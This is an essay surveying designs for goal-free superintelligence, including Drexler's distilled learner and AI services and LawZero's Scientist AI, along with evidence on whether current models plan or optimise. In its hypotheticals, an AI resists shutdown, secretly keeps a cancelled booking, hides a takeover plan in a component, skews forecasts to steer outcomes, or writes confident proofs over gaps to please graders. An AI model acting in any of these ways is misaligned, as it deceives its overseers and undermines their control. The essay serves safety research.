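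This shows how an unwanted goal could arise, but not how often one will. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They also said it was unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, defines wanting by behaviour, which avoids the question of what happens inside the model. On his definition, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

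Soares claims that this kind of wanting is more or less the same thing as the ability to complete long tasks. A large engineering project runs into unforeseen problems, and a system that turned to something else each time would rarely finish.

*The Road to Wanting*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the claim with examples from animals. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect it before taking the cricket in. Forty times, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, and each time she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. In another colony, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three attempts and took the cricket straight in. The second wasp's behaviour looks more like wanting, and it also works better.

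There is some evidence that more adaptable AI agents do better at harder tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results in which agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But more capable models tend to score higher on most tests, so the correlation might reflect general ability. Also, an agent that adapts to a software bug might not resist a person who tells it to stop.

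Soares also claims that the AI probably won't want exactly what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured humans who had many descendants, but humans wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, and later invented contraception. He argues that if an AI is good at overcoming obstacles and has the wrong goal, it would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

Paul Christiano replied that Soares was using "want" in two senses. A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around the obstacles, and it will do the same for Y if asked about Y instead. A person can therefore change what it "wants" by changing the request, but the arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a goal that people can't change.

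Suppose an AI agent is organising a conference, the venue floods, and the agent finds another. By Soares's definition, it wants the conference to take place. Now suppose the organisers cancel the conference. An agent that follows its latest instructions will send out refunds, while an agent with its own fixed goal might secretly keep the booking. Both can deal equally well with floods, so we can't tell which kind of agent we have from its success at the task.

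Soares had argued elsewhere that an oracle can't avoid this problem by writing out a complete plan in advance. A plan for a long series of experiments would have to cover every possible result, and there are far too many. People would therefore have to consult the oracle throughout the project and follow instructions they might not understand. This is a good reason to think that useful oracles will need close attention. But as a commenter on his post replied, people can ask after each result which action would be best. The oracle may then only be trying to give a good answer each time, even though it and the people together are steering towards a distant result.

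Another commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board, so skill at overcoming some obstacles doesn't automatically extend to all of them. The example is less reassuring for an AI that runs a company, because that AI would need to understand what its owners might do, including switching it off.

Even an agent with a goal in the world might not pursue it by every possible means. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards particular goals without maximising a utility function. She argues that perfect maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent. The conference organiser might reliably find venues without considering buying a hotel chain to secure one. According to a review of Soares's post, an AI could want both to finish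 a task and to act with integrity, and its desire for integrity could be strong enough to prevail when the two conflict.

Developers could try to train such restraint, but *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also on the book's website, argues that passivity conflicts with usefulness. It reports that when models acted lazily, AI companies retrained them to push harder, and predicts that difficult work such as developing cures will need more and more initiative. This prediction seems likely to hold for initiative within a task. The website also argues that it would be hard to make an AI that used its initiative only as its user intended, but the retraining of lazy models doesn't show this.

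One way to separate the two is to reward an AI for how it works instead of what it achieves. A commenter on Soares's post imagined training an AI for six-month projects by having a person look at an hour of its work and rate how promising each action seems. The AI would learn to take actions the person approves of, and would have less reason to secure the final result by other means. Ratings are also much quicker to collect than results, since ten projects in a row would take five years. But the AI might perform worse than one that learned from results, because it would never be rewarded for a good idea the person failed to recognise. If it performs much worse, companies will be under pressure to reward results, even when nobody has checked how the AI achieved them.

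## How could a superintelligence without goals be built?

Rewarding an AI for results makes it useful, but it can also lead training to favour systems that steer the world. Developers who wanted a superintelligence without goals would need another way to make it capable. Researchers have worked out three designs in some detail. One strips a powerful AI down to little more than its ability to learn, another divides the work among many limited services, and the third trains a system only to judge how likely statements are to be true.

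### Keeping the ability to learn and little else

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) starts from a scenario in which developers have an AI that can rapidly improve AI systems, nobody understands what is inside it, people will use it whatever the risk, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, which here means preferring the shortest program that does the job.

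Drexler writes the AI's ability to improve other systems as an operation:

Improve(base AI, object AI, measure) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to improve its score on a measure that developers choose. If they choose a measure of performance, they get a smarter AI. Drexler suggests that they choose size instead, so that the base AI has to produce the smallest system that can still pass a wide range of tests after studying suitable material. Because the system studies before it is tested, it must be able to learn but can start with little knowledge.

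Infants show that a learner can start without any vocabulary and pick up whichever language it hears. A compact learner would leave vocabulary out, because a dictionary takes up space and a teacher can easily supply one. It couldn't work out the missing words for itself, since it can't tell by reasoning alone whether its makers speak English or Chinese. The same is true of history, most of biology and physical constants such as the mass of the electron.

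Plans for acting in the world take up space too. Suppose the smallest learner that passes the tests is 8,000,000 bits long. Adding a plan to take over a particular data centre would require another 80,000 bits to identify the building, its software and its staff. Both versions pass, so distillation selects the shorter one, without the plan.

This is a search for short programs, with a set of tests in place of a number to print. The proof that no program can always find the shortest one is no obstacle, because Drexler asks only for the most compact learner that the base AI can construct with the resources it has. Developers would then turn the learner into useful tools:

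1. They teach it general skills for learning.
2. They make copies and teach each one a narrow field, controlling what information it receives. Drexler calls this "knowledge metering".
3. They can distil each specialist again, so that it keeps its skill but loses the ability to learn more.
4. They give it tasks and take its answers in a restricted format, such as equations or engineering specifications.
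5. They restore it from a saved copy before the next task, so that it doesn't accumulate information.

The argument from size is stronger for plans than for goals. A plan to seize a data centre needs many facts, but an instruction to gain control of whatever the system later discovers might take only a few hundred bits. Distillation would still remove the instruction if the learner worked equally well without it. But the shortest good learner might be a general reasoner that learns by pursuing goals. Demski had this fear about searches for short programs. Removing the goals would then make the learner longer or worse, so distillation would keep them.

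The later steps offer some protection in that case. A specialist in geometry that knows nothing about people or computers could do little to gain control, even if it wanted to. But it is hard to keep a specialist ignorant. A problem in aircraft design reveals the density of the air and the strength of gravity, and a superhuman reasoner might infer a good deal more. Drexler accepts that it can be extremely hard to judge how much such a system could infer.

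The base AI might also hide a plan inside a part that the learner needs. Drexler replies that distillation could build a new, compact part that does the same job, so developers could discard the old one without understanding it. This helps only if the AI doing the rebuilding isn't the one hiding the plan. The method therefore needs a safe starting point, and Drexler assumes either that the ability to improve AI systems arrives before dangerous agency, or that developers can return to an early, harmless version and redevelop that ability under controlled conditions.

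Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, because a deep learning system could have a short specification and still learn from gigabytes of data. Large language models have made the separation less clean, since they get much of their ability to learn from examples by training on vast amounts of text. He thought distillation might restore the separation in such cases, but his report outlines a strategy and doesn't test it.

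### Many services in place of one agent

A narrow specialist can solve only part of most problems, so Drexler suggested combining specialists, while warning that people could build a risky system out of safe components. Combination became the main idea of his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that superhuman general intelligence doesn't have to belong to a single system. Many AI services, each performing some task, could together do almost everything people want done, as long as they can also develop new services. Drexler calls this model "comprehensive AI services" and gives language translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe.

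This model avoids a weakness of the program-finder, which had only one superhuman ability. No single service would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but the whole collection might. If someone needed help in a field that no service covered, the collection could produce a new service for it.

The same approach could automate AI research. Suppose a hospital wants software that detects a rare eye disease. One service labels scans, another proposes designs for a neural network, a third trains the candidates and a fourth looks for mistakes. Doctors then decide whether to use the result. Engineers could use the same services to build a better network designer, which would speed up the next project. If the first generation of tools took a year and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, ten generations would take about four and a half years instead of ten.

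Drexler concludes that AI technology could improve itself rapidly without any agent that rewrites its own code. In his model, AI services can make agents, among other products, but progress doesn't depend on them. He also thinks people could guide and monitor the research without slowing it down, because their checks can take place outside its central loop.

But bounded services might together form a system with a goal. Drexler replies that even if every service is a rational agent, the group need not maximise a utility function. The factory directors whose majority votes went in a circle are one such group. However, a company with a board like that can still spend decades trying to sell more cars, so a group can have a goal without having a single utility function.

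Whether the services form a world optimiser depends largely on the feedback that connects them. Suppose an online shop has separate services for setting prices, choosing advertisements and handling complaints. If the managers judge the complaints service by how fairly it settles disputes, their feedback gives it no incentive to increase sales. If they then add a coordinator that adjusts all three services to increase profit, it may make complaints harder to submit because doing so raises profit. The shop as a whole would then be steering its customers, even though each service still did only its own job.

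Drexler lists "emergent agent-like behaviors" among the risks of his model of AI services, and writes that the conditions for avoiding them need further study. He adds that the services could make dangerous agents easier to develop and could help people who want to do harm. He expects competition to give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Customers already hand long tasks to commercially successful AI agents, which makes this forecast less certain but doesn't refute it.

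### A scientist that only explains

AI systems that translate or design aircraft can be safe partly because each knows or does so little. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single system with very broad knowledge and no goals, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to develop it. Scientist AI is modelled on an idealised theoretical scientist, who explains observations but doesn't run experiments. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, compares the system to the law of gravity, which predicts where an apple will fall regardless of who is lying under the tree.

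In both works, agency rests on three pillars, each of which is a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. Kitchen scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

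Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design keeps intelligence, tries to eliminate goal-directedness and greatly reduces affordances by limiting the system to outputting probabilities. A published probability can still do harm, for example by starting a run on a bank, so the case for safety depends mainly on the absence of goals.

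Developers don't get a system without goals by training an ordinary language model. People write to persuade, sell and deceive, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue goals. Developers then usually train the model further on what users like, which rewards the model for its effects on users.

### Turning claims into facts about who said what

LawZero addresses the first problem with contextualisation, which rewrites the training data so that every record is true. Suppose a manufacturer's website says "Varnish X is safe". The claim may be false, so the record becomes "The manufacturer's website stated in 2019 that varnish X is safe", which is true even if the varnish is poisonous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reserve plain factual wording for direct measurements, the results of computations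 and proven statements. They record nearly everything else as something somebody said, with the source and date.

"Varnish X is safe" then becomes a latent variable, a possible fact that nobody has directly observed but that might explain what people have observed. During training, the system must consider it as one explanation of the manufacturer's statement. Suppose the system begins with a 50% probability that the varnish is safe, and expects the manufacturer to call it safe 95% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. The statement raises the probability only slightly:

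(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

A laboratory then records that the varnish damaged lung cells. If the chance of that result is 2% for a safe varnish and 60% for an unsafe one, the probability that the varnish is safe falls to about 4%. A thousand websites that copied the manufacturer's claim would hardly change this, because they all trace back to one press release. Fornasiere and colleagues describe an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text might repeat the claim, while a contextualised system would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

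Users can then enter "Varnish X is safe" to get the probability that it is safe, or "A shop assistant said that varnish X is safe" to find out what a person would say. The system can answer the first question well without imitating a shop assistant.

This relies on the system understanding factual wording in fields where it has seen few confirmed facts. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a questioner asked Bengio (2025) which part of the programme might prove hardest. He answered that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. For instance, "X is safe" might come to mean "experts would call X safe". He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for drift with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't supply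 a finished algorithm.

### The generator and the estimator

A system that only assigned probabilities would be poor at finding new ideas, so Scientist AI has two parts. A generator produces hypotheses, explanations and arguments, and an estimator estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The 2025 proposal similarly divides the system into a world model, which produces theories, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions.

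Suppose a mathematician asks whether a conjecture is true and the estimator gives it 60%. The generator then suggests a proof in three steps. The estimator gives the first step a probability of 95%, the second 90% if the first holds, and the third 98% if both hold. All three hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%, so the conjecture now looks much more likely. A misleading argument from the generator should do little harm, because the estimator would give the argument's weak step a low probability. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore require neutrality only from the estimator.

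Bengio and colleagues suggest training the generator with generative flow networks, which produce each candidate with a frequency proportional to its score. If one theory has a probability of 80% and another 20%, the network should propose the first four times as often, whereas a search for the single best theory would always return the first. If the 20% theory says that a drug causes heart failure, ignoring it could be fatal.

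The network may still miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare this to exploring mountains with only an altimeter, since the explorer can't rule out a higher peak somewhere else. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. Its search would then at least include those, but its probabilities could be badly wrong if nobody had thought of the true theory.

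Scientist AI has no goals, so it also doesn't choose experiments. If two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives an event a probability of 90% and the other 10%, Scientist AI gives a probability of 50% and does nothing to find out which theory is right. People, or a separate program, can use its predictions to choose an experiment on which the theories disagree. Bengio and colleagues argue that there is therefore no need to train scientific agents by rewarding them for results, although someone still has to decide which experiments are worth the cost and the risk.

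### Training without consequences

Contextualisation doesn't prevent the system from choosing forecasts for their effects, so LawZero relies on consequence invariance for that. This means that nothing in training may depend on what happens because of the system's answers. Developers train the estimator on a fixed set of records. They can penalise it for disagreeing with what those records imply, but they can't release its forecasts, see how things turn out and reward it accordingly. They also can't save ten versions and keep the one that performed best in use. If they later record the results, they can add them only to the data for a new training run.

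Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. If a predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the counter will move right, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor with the goal of getting the counter to 5 could announce 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, but the counter would still drift towards 5.

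Left and right are interchangeable in this small world, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image answers at mirror-image positions. If it announces 75% at −3, it must announce 25% at +3. The predictor that steers the counter towards +5 announces 75% at both positions, which breaks the rule. A predictor that steered it towards 0 would not break the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. The general definition likewise rearranges possible futures that were equally likely beforehand and requires the answers to match.

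The protection is therefore only as strong as the symmetries in the world. Bengio and colleagues also impose the rule on the training process, but a partly trained predictor can still violate it through ordinary errors. They admit that the requirement is strong and hard to check from behaviour alone.

### The safety theorem

With unlimited computation, training would produce the posterior, which is the exact set of probabilities that follow from the data and the system's initial assumptions. Real training stops before that point, and a dangerous predictor might appear during training. The theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance of this at every step.

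The developers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control, and add a guardrail. The guardrail uses the predictor itself to estimate how much each answer would raise the risk of that event, and withholds answers that would raise it too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.

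The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands according to how far their answers are from the posterior overall, and states that

probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's initial settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or one in a million. This limit holds across all bands because the total chance is a weighted average of the chances within each band. For example, if 30% of training runs are in one band and 70% in another, the total chance is at most 0.3 millionths plus 0.7 millionths.

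Almost everything therefore depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio uses Go to argue for rarity. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 1 in 10²⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 664 bits of optimisation power. He thinks deceiving people into giving an AI more power would similarly require a long series of well-chosen answers.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present the figures as an illustration and add that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

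An appendix generalises the argument by treating a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and only 10 matter for the harm. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 10 contain on average 1% of its squared length. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they contain at least 10% is below 1 in 10³¹.

### How much the rarity assumption has to carry

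Training can find things that are rare at the start. Winning strategies in Go are just as rare among random strategies, yet AlphaGo learned to win because its training rewarded winning. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is supposed to find them. The argument therefore works only if C is also small. Bengio and colleagues expect this because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it would favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

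That reply is reasonable for a goal that does nothing to improve accuracy. It is weaker if, as Hubinger and others feared, the easiest way to become very accurate is to develop a general reasoner with goals. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a reasoner would have to give many coordinated false answers to cause harm, and that these would increase its distance from the posterior. But the reasoner might give them only in the rare situations where they mattered, which might increase its overall distance very little. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this by requiring that training give significant weight to questions about safety.

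Errors can also share a cause. The chatbot's guardrail might, for example, wrongly treat flattery as always harmless and so approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, at least 1% would make all 10,000 errors, far more than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Neural networks apply what they learn to similar cases, so we should expect linked errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can break down if a network's errors tend to fall along the dimensions that matter for harm.

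Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors from different random starting points and looking for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. This search could refute the assumption by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the assumption by finding none. The bands that matter most would be especially hard to sample, because a random network is almost never accurate. The paper reports no experiments. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues said that the work was under way and that they planned to test each component.

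The theorem also leaves out several ways in which the system could cause harm:

- It doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, or several predictors interacting.
- It assumes that the guardrail would be adequate even with perfect posterior probabilities. If the guardrail allows any answer that adds less than 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, 100 answers could together raise the risk from 1% to nearly 2.7%.
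- It treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. This is wrong for a collision warning, for example.

Another gap is that the theorem defines dangerous predictors by the posterior, not by the truth. The posterior would be untrustworthy if the malign prior argument were correct and a theory about manipulative simulators came to dominate it. Bengio and colleagues reply that people could discover such a theory by asking for explanations, and that a posterior that gave weight to the theory would predict harm and so make the guardrail more cautious. But manipulators who controlled the predictions could also make the posterior predict no harm, and the predictor would then count as safe under the theorem.

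### Forecasts that affect the world

The 2025 proposal would let the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Like the counterfactual oracle, this design removes a reason to manipulate people but makes the predictions less accurate. They could miss more than the effects of the forecast itself, because running the system also uses electricity and computer chips and employs people who would otherwise be doing something else.

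The 2026 version deals with this more directly. Developers train the estimator to answer questions of the form "What would the probability be if you announced q?" A separate program, the scaffold, looks for a value of q that would remain correct once announced. In the earlier concert example, it would announce 60%. In the bank example, both 10% and 99% would remain correct, so the scaffold must choose between them. The developers could program it to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which is 10%.

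This answers the objection about accuracy if the estimator can judge the effects of announcements that nobody has made, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The solution also reintroduces a goal, because the scaffold now chooses a forecast based on its effect on depositors. Bengio and colleagues accept this and require the scaffold to follow explicit rules that people can audit. A rule in readable code is easier to check than a preference hidden in a neural network, but the people who write it could still choose the wrong rule.

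### Putting the predictor inside an agent

Someone could also add a goal deliberately. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of the greenhouse loop in which a program repeatedly queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some aim, then carries out the answer. A neutral estimator would make the resulting agent more dangerous if misused, because its plans would be based on more accurate forecasts.

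The main technical reply is a guardrail that withholds predictions when releasing them is too likely to cause harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a harm its designers have specified, so the system returns no prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest restricting public users to factual questions and refusing questions about what agents would do, which would stop people from asking how an expert chemist would make a drug.

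These protections work only while whoever controls the predictor keeps them on. Someone who stole the predictor, or a government that wanted a military agent, could remove them. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures aren't enough and call for laws and international treaties.

They also want Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents by estimating whether each proposed action would cause harm. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a less capable one might approve a plan whose purpose it couldn't see. Developers would therefore have to keep improving the guardrail as fast as the agents, under the same competitive pressure that leads companies to build agents.

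### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it optimises | Where goals could enter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled learner | Size, subject to passing tests of learning | The AI that does the distilling; a short learner that works by pursuing goals; the way people combine specialists | Deep learning separated short learning methods from large amounts of data; no test of distillation |
| AI services | Performance on each bounded task | A coordinator that adjusts the services for an overall result; agents that the services help to build | Many narrow services exist; no proof that a complete set would stay free of goals |
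| Scientist AI | Agreement with the posterior | Accidents in training; the scaffold's rules; a user's loop | A theorem that depends on untested assumptions; no reported experiments |

All three designs use powerful search optimisers, but none needs a learned system that ranks states of the world. The services design has the best practical support, since people already use narrow AI systems, but it also leaves people the most freedom to connect those systems into an agent. Distillation is the hardest to test before the stakes are high, because it starts with an AI that can already improve other AIs.

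Scientist AI has the most precise argument for safety, and developers could begin testing parts of it on small models. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on contextualised data to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. A good result would support the method but wouldn't show whether goals appear at superhuman levels of ability. The experiment also wouldn't reproduce the full design, in which developers train the predictor from scratch so that it never learns to imitate people.

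## Do the most capable AI systems now behave like optimisers?

The most capable AI systems today are language models, which developers train first on human text and then by reinforcement learning. Developers haven't built a distilled learner or a Scientist AI that outperforms people across many fields. But some language models now do superhuman work, so we can ask whether they only search for good answers or also act to bring about particular outcomes in the world.

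### Mathematics from a single prompt

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers in which an unreleased model solved or made partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%.

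Specialists had worked on some of these problems for decades. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximate answer is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. Another paper proves that random choices don't extend what a computer can do with very little memory.

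About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and repaired 14 others.

The procedure looks like the use of a tool. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. People chose the problems and decided what to do with the papers. The model didn't need to raise money, recruit anyone or run an experiment.

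These results are good evidence that a system can do some superhuman work without taking a long series of actions in the world. They are consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he had already conceded that developers could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent. He described building an equally safe system for experimental science as a harder problem, and the results show how far the first kind of work can go before anyone has solved it.

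### How such a model searches

OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model. It attributed an earlier model's good results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation during reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that the earlier model used no tools.

Training of this kind usually has four steps:

1. The model writes out a long line of reasoning about a problem, followed by an answer.
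2. A checker scores the answer.
3. Training makes the words in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. The developers repeat this with a vast number of problems.

The model can learn habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as trying a small case first or abandoning an approach that leads to a contradiction. When it later works on an open problem for three hours, it can use those habits to search through possible arguments. This makes it a search optimiser over proofs, but the procedure doesn't require it to rank states of the world.

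But if people or other models grade the proofs, training rewards whatever convinces the grader, and the model might learn to write confidently where its argument has a gap. It would then be choosing words for their effect on a reader, which is a small step towards steering. This is less likely with the proof checker Lean, which accepts only steps that follow from its rules. A model could still prove a slightly different statement from the one people wanted. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

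We also know little about what the model did during those three hours. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that outsiders don't know the model's architecture, how it was trained or whether the model repeatedly checked its proofs with Lean. He concludes that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or a clever method that works only where a computer can verify the answers. His complaint that nobody knows the failure rate is weaker, since OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried.

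The same model can also work in a much less tool-like way. OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* credits the model with resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The October announcement links to that result when it mentions the model behind the new papers. OpenAI used thousands of agents on the problem, according to Conover (2026), *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours, according to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

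Thousands of agents that divide up work and exchange messages resemble an organisation more than a calculator. They were all still working towards a proof, so they needn't have been world optimisers. But people could use the same software and coordination to change something in the world, so whether a model works as a tool depends partly on how people use it.

The October papers also illustrate Yudkowsky's worry about explaining a plan to its user. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, but she could not read the paper on it without help from AI and called its central construction "alien craziness". Aaronson wrote that hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs. People can still trust a proof that Lean has checked, provided it proves the right statement. Nobody has a similar checker for a plan to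 build a dam or reform a bank, so an equally obscure plan would be much more dangerous to follow.

### Planning a rhyme

Looking inside a model might show whether it is aiming at something. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looks inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. It identifies features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to concepts, and traces how they influence one another and the model's output.

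In one experiment, a language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". Because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, it could have selected a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The researchers changed these features to test whether they affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word about 70% of the time. The model was therefore using the feature to choose the earlier words as well as the last one.

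This is strong evidence of planning in these examples, because when the researchers changed the plan, the line changed with it. But the method relies on a simplified replacement for parts of the network, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other models don't always plan in this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) sets out causal tests for planning and applies them to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In these tests, the model completed the same kind of poem by improvising. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar. Further training on instructions refined planning that was already there.

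A model can plan its output without aiming to affect anything beyond it. The rhyming model chose its words so that the line would end in "rabbit", and that plan concerned only the line. Suppose a charity uses a model to write letters to donors. The model might plan to end a letter with a child's name because good letters in its training data end that way, or because it predicts that the name will make the reader give more money. Both are plans, but only the second depends on the letter's predicted effect on the reader. A researcher who found the child's name active early in the network would still need to find out which reason explained the choice.

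In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a kind of planning closer to steering. They studied a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can trap a box in a corner permanently, so the player has to think ahead. The network's designers had trained it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a planning algorithm.

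The researchers could read the network's planned direction for pushing each box from its activity. The plans became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before moving, and when the researchers changed the activity, the network carried out a different plan. The network was comparing moves by their predicted effects on the boxes, which makes it a small example of the learned optimisation that Hubinger and colleagues described in theory.

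The network's actions affect only a grid of squares. It can't buy another computer or stop its owner from closing the game, and representing either possibility wouldn't help it play. The experiment shows that training on results can produce internal planning over consequences, but not that a language model trained on a much wider range of tasks plans over consequences in the real world.

### Do models have stable preferences?

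A world optimiser needs some ranking of outcomes, so researchers have looked for one in language models' choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote several hundred short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from small gifts of money to changes in world affairs, and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position.

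They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model's chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts its argument into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the argument is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

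More capable models fitted this description better. Their preferences were circular less often, in fewer than 1% of cases for the largest models. The value they placed on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. The utilities weren't always ones developers would want. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than in others.

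These results count against the view that a model's answers about values are just noise. But the models had to choose one of two options, so they had no way to report a preferential gap. If a model with such a gap always chose the first option, it would choose each option half the time across the two orders and so look indifferent.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested models on questions about cultural values. The models' apparent preferences changed when the questions were presented differently, and their answers on some cultural dimensions didn't predict their answers on others. A utility function that fits a model's answers in one format may therefore describe only those answers, not a ranking the model uses elsewhere.

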